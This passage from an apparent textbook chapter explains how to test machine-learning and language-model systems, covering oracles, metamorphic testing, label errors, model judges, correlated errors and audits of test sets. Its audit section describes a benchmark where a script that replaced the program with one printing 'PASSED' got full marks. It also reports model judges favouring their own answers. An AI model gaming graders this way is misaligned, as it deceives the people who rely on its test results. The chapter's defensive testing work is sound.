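A tester who looks only where the data seem thin or the objective seems risky will miss faults that nobody expected. Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner and stored its images with the colours inverted only when they looked through images by hand. OpenAI began investigating its models' verbal habits after users complained. Before the GPT-4o update, the results of the planned tests looked good, but some expert testers who had simply talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

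The clinic should therefore draw some test messages at random, without using what the tester learned from the training data. Suppose that patients dictate 10% of urgent messages to their phones, that these messages arrive without punctuation, and that the system misses 20% of them. Nobody recorded which patients dictate, so counting messages in the data would not reveal the problem. But a random sample of 300 urgent messages would include about six of these misses, with only a 0.2% chance of including none.

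The tester still needs the Spanish slice, because the random sample would contain only one or two urgent messages in Spanish. The tester could also ask a nurse who has never seen the training data to spend an afternoon writing to the system about whatever comes to mind.

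## Deciding what output to expect

A message that a patient dictated to her phone is useful as a test only if someone can decide which queue it belongs in. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, described programs for which nobody can make that kind of decision, because the right output is unknown or would take too much work to determine. Engineers who simulate the airflow over a new wing, for instance, run the program because they can't do the calculation themselves.

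An oracle for such a program can miss faults by accepting wrong outputs, or raise false alarms by rejecting right ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle *sound* if it accepts only right outputs and *complete* if it accepts every right output. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

Language models make it harder to decide what output to expect. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives four reasons: their outputs are open-ended, one input can have several good answers, small differences in context matter, and answers vary between runs. Developers who adapt a ready-made model may also have no labelled data, because they didn't need any to build the system. The clinic's model is easier to test because it has only two possible answers. But if the clinic also used it to draft replies to patients, two good drafts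 might share few words.

Experts disagree as well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged whether 50 answers from medical AI were appropriate, and their agreement had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.47. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. If two nurses each mark 90 of 100 messages urgent and agree on 86, that sounds impressive, but chance alone would give 82:

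```
kappa = (86 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.22
```

### Six kinds of oracle

The table lists the main kinds of oracle, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Oracle | What the tester needs to know | How it fails | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label | The right answer to each input | The label is wrong, or other answers are right too | A nurse has marked the message urgent |
| Executable check | How to calculate the answer | The calculation has a mistake or covers only some inputs | A program works out the mark from a baby's age and temperature |
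| Rule for every output | Something all right answers have in common | Wrong answers can have it too | The answer must be "urgent" or "routine" |
| Metamorphic relation | How the answer should respond to a change in the input | Both answers are wrong, or the change altered the meaning | A remark about parking must not change the mark |
| Comparison with another system | Where to find a second system for the same task | Both systems make the same mistake, or only the second is wrong | Another supplier's system marks the same message |
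| Scoring against written criteria | What a good answer contains | The criteria are vague or the judge applies them badly | A nurse or a model scores a drafted reply |

The order is only a guide. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies that used language models to test software. It argues that an oracle is only as trustworthy as the basis for its verdicts, and accepts that a faulty specification can be a worse basis than a well-tested second program. It also points out that "a model judged it" describes how someone reached a verdict but gives no reason to believe it. A judge that applies the nurses' list of emergency signs relies on the nurses' judgment, while one that simply answers "Is this urgent?" relies on whatever it learned in training.

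### When the label is wrong

Checking an output against a label is easy, but it works only if the label is correct and is the only acceptable answer. The second condition failed for one task in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which asked models to name the relation between two people or things in a text. The dataset gave several possible relations for each text, and the researchers kept one at random as the label. About 87% of the models' answers did not match the label, compared with 18% to 29% in the other three tasks. Many of the mismatched answers were probably right. For example, a model might call Charles II the "successor" of Charles I when the label was "son".

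Labels that are simply wrong do more damage as a system improves. Suppose the clinic's system marks 95% of 1,000 messages correctly, and 3% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the system's mistakes:

```
system right, label wrong:  0.95 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 28.5
system wrong, label right:  0.05 × 0.97 × 1,000 = 48.5
```

The tester sees 77 apparent failures, and 37% of them come from mistakes in the labels. If the developers raise the system's accuracy to 99%, she sees about 39 apparent failures, and the share that comes from mistakes in the labels rises to 75%.

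If a nurse rechecks the failures but not the passes, the corrected score can only go up. In this example, the system and the label are both wrong on just one or two of the messages that passed. There would be many more if the system had learned one clinic's habit of marking allergic reactions as routine. The nurse should therefore also recheck a random sample of the passes.

When there are too many labels to recheck, disagreement between models can help find the doubtful ones. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, describes how researchers trained several kinds of model on the same data and looked for examples on which the models' predictions differed. Some of these examples had ambiguous labels. For instance, a picture of a bucket of oranges could reasonably be labelled either "bucket" or "oranges".

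### Answers and rules that a program can check

Sometimes a program can calculate the right answer. The nurses agreed that a temperature of 38 °C or more in a baby under three months old is always urgent. The tester can write a program that picks a birth date and a temperature, puts them into a message and checks whether the rule applies. It could produce 500 messages with expected marks in seconds, though they would sound less natural than parents' own messages.

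This oracle is partial. If the baby's temperature is 37.5 °C, the rule doesn't apply, and the program can't determine which mark is right. The program may also contain a mistake. If it treats three months as 90 days, it will wrongly leave out a feverish baby born on 1 March whose parent writes on 31 May, because that baby is 91 days old but not yet three months old.

Testers can also calculate the expected answers to harder questions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes tests of a language model that explains decisions in a system with known states and actions. A model checker, a program that analyses such a system exactly, calculates how good each available action is, and the testers compare the language model's answers with those results. The method requires a precise mathematical description of the system, so it cannot be used for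 a patient's throat, for which no such description exists.

Writing a rule that every output must obey requires less knowledge. The clinic's model must answer "urgent" or "routine", and the software must put each message in exactly one queue. A program can check both rules on every message the clinic receives with almost no effort, but a system that marked every message as routine would pass. Mughal and Bilal give the example that any year a program identifies as a leap year must be divisible by 4. This rule would catch a program that accepted 2023, but not one that wrongly accepted 1900.

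### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right mark for a message may still know that a certain change shouldn't affect it. According to Terragni, three researchers, Chen, Cheung and Yiu, turned this idea into a testing method in 1998. If *f* is the system and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are inputs, a *metamorphic relation* has the form:

```
R_i(x1, ..., xn)  ⇒  R_o(f(x1), ..., f(xn))
```

*R_i* is a relation between the inputs and *R_o* is a relation between the outputs. Whenever *R_i* holds, *R_o* should hold too, and a test raises an alarm if it doesn't.

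At the clinic, *R_i* could be "*x*₂ is *x*₁ with an irrelevant sentence added", and *R_o* could be "*f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂)". Take these two messages:

- *x*₁: "My throat has felt tight since I took the new tablets."
- *x*₂: "My throat has felt tight since I took the new tablets. By the way, your car park was full last week."

If the system marks the first urgent and the second routine, the tester knows without asking a nurse that one of the marks must be wrong. If it marks both routine, the relation holds and the test passes, even though both marks are wrong.

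A relation can also allow the outputs to differ. For example, it could require that raising the patient's temperature in a message never moves the message from the urgent queue to the routine one. The tester should apply this only to temperatures above about 37 °C, because a patient at 34 °C may be dangerously cold, and a higher reading would then be less worrying.

Once she has written a relation, she can apply it to thousands of old messages without labelling them. Cho and colleagues studied how well this works for language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, and collected 191 different relations. They implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment,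 and identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related.

On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes their testing tool, gives an example from GPT-4o. The model was asked what features glaciers form and had to answer using only a passage that gave "cirque" as the name for the area where a glacier forms. It correctly answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" when the tool added some random spaces to the input.

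### How many alarms are real

The researchers then checked 937 violations by hand (one part of the paper gives 967) and judged about 60% of them to be real faults. For the clinic, similar rates would mean:

```
1,000 pairs × 18% violations = 180 alarms
180 alarms  × 60% real       = 108 real faults
```

The other 72 alarms would be false. A nurse who needs two minutes per alarm can check all 180 in six hours, whereas labelling 1,000 messages at the same speed would take 33 hours.

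These figures are approximate because Cho and colleagues checked about the same number of violations for every combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many each had produced. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. For example, a program that introduced spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms occurred because the software that compared the answers sometimes failed to recognise that two differently worded answers meant the same thing. The clinic wouldn't have this problem because its system gives one of only two words.

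Missed faults are a bigger limitation. In about 27% of the tests, the first answer was wrong according to its label, but the relation still held. In another 10%, the first answer was wrong and the test raised an alarm. The relations therefore caught only about a quarter of the wrong first answers, though this estimate is rough because the labels are imperfect. However, 11% of the tests raised an alarm when the first answer was right. Where those alarms were real, the fault was probably in the second answer, and a tester with labels for only the original inputs would have missed it.

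*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, though these are no longer the best available. The researchers wrote logic puzzles in formal notation, changed them using laws that preserve their meaning exactly, and translated both versions into English. For example, "all birds can fly" became "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The six models gave different answers to the two versions in 21% to 29% of 3,091 pairs. GPT-5.2 solved 73% of the original puzzles but answered both versions correctly in only 57% of pairs. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols caused about twice as many inconsistent answers as rearranging the premises.

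Zhou and colleagues found 5 false alarms in a sample of 360, or 1.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because people checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged. Even so, exact changes seem to produce far fewer false alarms than loose paraphrases. They still miss faults, since in 14% to 22% of pairs the models answered both puzzles wrongly and the test raised no alarm.

### Comparing two systems

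Testers can also send the same messages to a second system and look for different marks. Disagreement shows that at least one system is wrong but not which one. If the clinic's system misses 5% of urgent messages, the other supplier's misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 23% of urgent messages. The clinic's system will be wrong in only about a sixth of those cases:

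```
only the clinic's system wrong:  0.05 × 0.80 =  4%
only the other system wrong:     0.95 × 0.20 = 19%
```

Agreement between systems is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes, and Marijan and Gotlieb warn that separately written programs sometimes do. Mughal and Bilal therefore put most trust in an independently developed second program, and least in several programs written by the same language model. A tester can also compare a system with its previous version, which shows what retraining changed but not the faults both versions share.

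### Judges with written criteria

The tester has no exact label or formula for the clinic's drafted replies. She can write criteria, such as "tells the patient when to call an ambulance", and have a nurse or a language model check whether each draft meets them. A model is much cheaper than a nurse, but it may misjudge the same drafts that the system gets wrong.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the majority verdict of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with that of physicians on 799 decisions from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The models' macro F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.69, depending on their instructions.

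Macro F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so both verdicts count equally. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the true cases it finds. If 80% of drafts meet a criterion, a judge that always answers "met" is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44. Scores of 0.62 to 0.69 are therefore better than they may look, but still too low for the judge to replace a physician. The models did little or no reasoning before giving their verdicts, so they might do better with more.

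Han and Kim also tried to improve the criteria by rewriting the ones the judges disagreed on. For summaries of news articles, this raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but didn't detectably change their agreement with experts. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that five models are right because they agree.

Other studies report much better agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 items. That figure is not corrected for chance, and it comes from judging a single model's answers. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57).

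The results vary so much partly because some criteria are easier to apply than others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A panel of models agreed with a human consensus with a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore advises checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

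How closely a model judge agrees with human raters also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. Agreement can depend on who wrote the text as well. *BenGER* (2026) studied the grading of solutions to German legal cases. By the study's criterion, a model could replace the expert when grading solutions written by people, but not those written by other models. A model writes all of the clinic's drafts, so the tester should check the judge on model-written drafts.

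She could have two nurses score 200 drafts, then compare the judge with each nurse and the nurses with each other. This also lets her correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the drafts that the nurses consider good and 30% of those they consider bad. If it accepts 88.5% of a new batch, the share of good drafts is:

```
(0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90
```

If the share of good drafts later falls to 80%, the judge will accept 82%, so a drop of 10 percentage points will look like a drop of 6.5. The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, so she should repeat the check when the developers change the system or the judge.

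### Expected results for a system that varies

Whichever oracle the tester uses, the expected result has to allow for scores that vary between runs. If the clinic's system is right 90% of the time, it will pass ten repeats in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the tester should set the expected result as a pass rate with a margin for chance.

Suppose the clinic would accept a system that is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of unclear message, but not one that is right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each system would pass under two rules.

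| Rule | 90% system passes | 80% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 of 10 runs | 74% | 38% |
| At least 86 of 100 runs | 93% | 8% |

Ten runs are too few to tell the two systems apart. For a message about crushing chest pain, the clinic would want a rate far above 90%, and the tester would need many more runs to confirm it.

An average rate can also hide how the errors are distributed. A system that is right 90% of the time across 100 messages might be right in nine runs out of ten on every message, or it might always be right on 90 messages and always wrong on the other 10. Running each message ten times will usually show which is the case, because about 35 messages would pass all ten runs in the first situation and 90 would in the second. The difference matters for the repair, because taking the majority of three runs would raise the rate from 90% to 97% in the first situation but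 change nothing in the second.

Random variation can also look like a broken metamorphic relation. If a system is right 90% of the time on every message, two runs of the same message will give different marks 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Cho and colleagues happened to find the same average violation rate, but chance doesn't explain all of their violations. When they repeated each of the 99,099 failing tests nine more times, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. The clinic's tester should also run some unchanged messages twice. If the marks differ for 5% of unchanged pairs and 12% of pairs with the parking remark, the remark probably accounts for about 7 of those 12 percentage points.

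### Choosing an oracle for each claim

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what a tester would point to if somebody challenged a verdict. To defend the clinic's claim that the system misses less than 1% of urgent messages, the tester needs a nurse's judgement of each message in a random sample. Metamorphic relations can't support that claim because they don't detect messages the system consistently gets wrong. They are more useful for searching thousands of unlabelled messages for faults. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations suited to their own system, and to watch whether the violation rate rises after a change.

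The cheaper oracles can also save the nurses time. The tester can calculate the expected marks for babies with a fever, check the format of every answer automatically, and ask the nurses to label messages on which two systems disagree. Like the pairwise tests, messages chosen for disagreement can't count towards the random sample.

The nurses will disagree about some messages, and the clinic has to decide what output to expect for those. It could follow the majority of three nurses, or accept either mark. Because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, it might instead expect "urgent" whenever any of the three says so. But if each nurse independently marks 5% of routine messages as urgent by mistake, that rule would give about 14% of routine messages the wrong expected mark (1 − 0.95³). The clinic should choose its rule before anyone sees the system's answers, so that nobody can pick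 the rule that gives the best score.

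## How tests come to repeat the system's own assumptions

If the clinic chose its rule for disputed messages after seeing the system's answers, those answers could influence the tests' expected outputs. The same thing can happen less visibly when the expected output comes from the system, its code, its training data or its makers' idea of the task. Any mistake in that source then appears in both the actual and the expected output, so the two match and the test passes.

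### The same mistake on both sides

At the three clinics, staff read overnight messages at eight the next morning. By then many of the patients felt better or had gone to hospital, and staff got into the habit of marking night messages as routine. The supplier trained the model on those marks and held some back for testing.

In an example with 400 held-out night messages, a nurse marks them afresh without seeing when patients sent them, and considers 40 urgent. Staff had marked only 16 of those 40 urgent and the other 384 messages routine. The table compares a system that has learned the staff's habit perfectly with one that uses symptoms alone.

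| System | Agrees with the old marks | Urgent messages it finds, by the nurse's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned the habit | 400 of 400 | 16 of 40 |
| Goes by symptoms | 376 of 400 | 40 of 40 |

Under the old marks, the worse system gets a perfect score and 24 of the better system's correct warnings count as false alarms. Hiding the time from the model might not help, because the model could learn the same pattern from phrases like "it woke me up".

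Expected outputs from other sources can go wrong in the same way:

| Source of the expected output | Mistake | Why the test passes |
|---|---|---|
| The system's earlier answers | Last year's version marked swollen throats routine when patients wrote in Spanish | The tester saved last year's marks as the right ones |
| The code | The filter cuts off symptoms after 2,000 characters | The tester read the filter and expects the cut |
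| The makers' idea of the task | Developers and tester both take "the same day" to mean the next working day | The tester expects "routine" for an infected wound on a Saturday |

A metamorphic relation could expose that the system marks messages differently at night. The tester sends the same message stamped 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. and expects the same mark both times. This test doesn't depend on the old marks, but she has to suspect that the time of day matters before she can design it.

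### Tests written after the code

Programmers increasingly ask one AI model to write both a program and its tests. Suppose the library's programmer has typed 0.30 instead of 0.20 and asks a model to test the program. After reading the code, the model may write a test that checks for a fee of 3 euros on a book ten days late, and that test passes. If the model had read only the four requirements, its test would check for 2 euros and expose the error.

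*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in the Python benchmarks HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's own tests, so the faults were the models' own mistakes. They dropped solutions that failed more than half of those tests, since such faults are easy to find. For each task, they used the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests.

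A fault counted as detected if a new test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it started afresh with only the task description. The gap appeared in all five models, ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Showing a model the code in a new conversation had a similar effect, lowering detection by 13.2 points on average. Adding the task description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. The self-checking prompt led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they detected fewer faults.

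Even 25% is low, partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. Another reason may be that a model that has misread a task once will misread it again in a new conversation.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), an earlier study of 24 Java projects, found that models' oracles mostly captured what a program did rather than what it should do. Meaningful names in the tests raised performance by up to 15.4%, presumably because a name such as "childPaysNothing" contains part of the requirement. The models in that study are now old.

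*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) also provides some direct evidence about oracles written without the code. Five models wrote oracles from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library. For four of the models, the oracles agreed with a requirements-based reference 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points more often than with the program's actual behaviour. Gemma-3n's oracles agreed slightly more often with the program's behaviour. This was a small pilot, and the researchers worked out the requirements from the bug fixes and then wrote the reference themselves, so a single misreading could have affected both. The best model disagreed with the reference about 11% of the time.

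### Tests that protect a fault

The test that expects 3 euros does further harm when somebody corrects the rate to 20 cents, because it then fails. The programmer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and may decide to undo the correction. A test that passes on faulty behaviour and fails once the fault is corrected is a *fault-enforcing test*. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify tests by running each one on both versions of a program:

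| | Passes on the correct version | Fails on the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty version | Weak | Fault-enforcing |
| Fails on the faulty version | Fault-revealing | Invalid |

The researchers studied 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. A program injected faults by making 60,780 small alterations in or near the changed code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. The researchers kept the faults that a project's own tests missed but that a model could detect with a test written for the purpose. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and had it write a regression test, which is meant to show whether later changes alter existing behaviour.

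| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error.

Most tools make this worse by keeping a generated test only if it passes on the current code, and repairing or discarding the rest. When the current code is faulty, every test that passes is either weak or fault-enforcing. Suppose a model writes 20 tests of the library's late fee, of which 12 correctly expect 20 cents a day and 8 expect the 30 cents that the faulty program charges. The tool discards the 12 correct tests. If it repairs them by copying in the fee the program returned, all 20 tests enforce the fault.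 The study has fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after six rounds of repair, which an ordinary tool would have discarded.

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 faults and their fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, reinserting each fault into every new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out of the study because developers had rewritten the altered lines, and only seven came to detect the fault. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases for SciPy, 8% for pandas and 6% for Qiskit.

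The figures show that ordinary development rarely disturbs a fault-enforcing test, but they don't show that people would overlook one, because the real developers never saw these faults or tests. Injected faults also differ from real ones, and some were unrealistically obvious, which probably inflates the fault-revealing share. Only one model wrote the tests. A stronger one might more often write tests that contradict the code, but that wouldn't help much if the tool still discarded every test that failed.

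### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Marijan and Gotlieb warn about taking expected outputs from a second program by a different author. They base the warning on an experiment by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

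Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, while their individual failure rates would give only about 126 such cases if they failed independently. Two of the inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and each shared fault that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson don't think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people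 make mistakes in the same places.

The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. A program counted as failing on an input if at least one of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input in different ways, and a tester comparing their results would then still notice a problem.

Cost long discouraged people from writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because AI-written code is cheap. Whether it works depends partly on how often language models make the same mistakes.

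### Correlated errors between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have picked the same one a third of the time. Across 71 models, pairs picked the same one 60% of the time on average. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

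*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

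```
votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)
      = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
```

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

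Correlation also changes what the clinic can learn by comparing two systems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it applies equally to missed messages. If the systems miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of urgent messages and their misses have correlation *ρ*:

```
both miss = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))
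```

In the earlier example, the clinic's system missed 5% of urgent messages, the other supplier's missed 20%, and their misses were independent. The table shows how much less a comparison reveals when the misses are correlated.

| Correlation | Both systems miss | Share of the clinic system's misses that the comparison exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% | None |

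Choosing a second model from another family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 models with public weights and read each model's verdicts on true and false claims from its activations. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The first term of the formula explains why a less accurate second model adds joint errors even if its errors are less correlated with the first model's. The clinic should therefore choose a second model that is accurate as well as different.

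Testers can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models the same pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The clinic could do this with "this message needs attention today" and "this message can wait until tomorrow". The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent.

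### Judges that favour similar models

A model used as a judge can pass on its mistakes in the same way. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's company, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge, which got no credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong.

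Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Answer quality can't explain this difference, because both rankings concern the same text. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest.

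The clinic would face this problem directly if it used one model both to draft replies and to score them. Scoring them with a different model from the same family might not solve it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older models with public weights, and no model judged its own output. Judges still gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Adjusting for human ratings of quality did not reduce the effect.

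Judges may favor their own family's answers partly because the text is familiar. They gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. The clinic could check its judge by having both nurses and the judge rank drafts from several models, then seeing whether the judge ranks its own family's drafts higher than the nurses do.

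### Using the code for inputs but not for answers

Testers would lose too much if they never read the implementation. No requirement mentioned the filter branch that deleted messages with web links, and an engineer found it by reading the code. Requirements are often incomplete, and the code may be the only record of what a program does in an unusual case.

Experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues suggest a way to keep the benefit of seeing the code. They counted a fault as *triggered* if a test's input made the faulty and correct programs give different outputs, regardless of the output the test expected. Tests based only on the task description detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. Many tests written with the code in view therefore seem to have combined a useful input with a wrong expected output. The researchers didn't check the expected outputs directly, but neither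 the number of tests nor their coverage explained the difference.

A tester can therefore use the code and data to choose inputs, and take the answers from somewhere else:

| What the tester discovers | Input to try | Answer taken from the code or data | Answer taken from the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter cuts messages after 2,000 characters | Chest pain first mentioned at character 2,001 | Routine | Urgent |
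| Staff marked few night messages urgent | A swelling throat at 3 a.m. | Routine | Urgent |
| The library program has no line about age | A child returns a book ten days late | 2 euros | Nothing |

At the clinic, an engineer could read the filter's code and write the test messages, and a nurse who has seen neither the code nor the system's answers could decide how to mark them. If a model supplies the expected answers instead, the tester should give it only the requirements and the inputs, in a new conversation. When the system's answer differs from the expected one, somebody has to decide which is wrong before anyone changes the test.

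The nurse can also share the system's assumptions. A nurse who spent years marking night messages as routine may do so again, so the clinic should hide the time of each message and ask a nurse from elsewhere to mark them. The tester should also write her first tests from the requirements before she opens the code, because once she has read it, she may think mainly of the cases it handles.

Taking expected outputs from the current system is still reasonable when the purpose is to detect changes. Before retraining, the clinic could save the system's marks on 5,000 old messages and have a nurse read every message whose mark changes afterwards. It should label the saved marks "current behaviour, unchecked" and not count matches as evidence that the system is right. Otherwise, if the developers correct the model's night-time error, somebody may mistake the 24 messages newly marked urgent for a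 fault and reintroduce the error.

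## Checking the tests before trusting the results

When a system fails a test, the test may be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised set of programming tasks for AI systems, calls a task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Testers can find out how far a test set falls short of this standard by first running it on systems whose quality they already know.

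### An audit in five steps

1. Run the tests on several correct solutions that work differently. One correct library program multiplies the days by 20 cents and then reduces the fee to 10 euros. Another limits the days to 50 and then multiplies. A test that looks for 12 euros before the reduction, for a book 60 days late, would wrongly reject the program that limits the days.
2. Run them on systems known to be faulty. If last year's version of the clinic's system marked swollen throats routine when patients wrote in Spanish, it should fail.
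3. Run them on trivial systems. A one-line program that marks every message urgent gets all 299 urgent messages right, so a test set without routine messages would pass it.
4. Have people who did not write the tests work out the expected outputs from the requirements alone.
5. Read the failures and a sample of the passes.

No system marks every message correctly, so the clinic can't follow the first step exactly. But to test the scoring of drafted replies, three nurses could each write a good answer to the same patient. If any of these answers fails the scoring criteria, the criteria are probably too narrow.

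The trivial check takes little effort and can expose serious problems. In the benchmark that Dan and colleagues revised, a script that fixed nothing but replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" got full marks. The grading software ran in the same environment as the AI system, so it used the replacement. The revised version grades each solution in a clean environment. Every task now rejects an empty solution and accepts the *reference solution*, the one known correct answer that the tests were written against.

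Dan and colleagues also used a strict form of the fourth step. Whenever an engineer corrected a task's instructions in response to an audit warning, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from the corrected instructions. The team kept the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests.

Suppose the clinic's system passes 900 tests and a nurse rereads 50 of the passes. If she finds 2 that should have failed, the best estimate is 36 wrong passes in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 123. Rereading more passes would narrow that range.

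### Seeded faults

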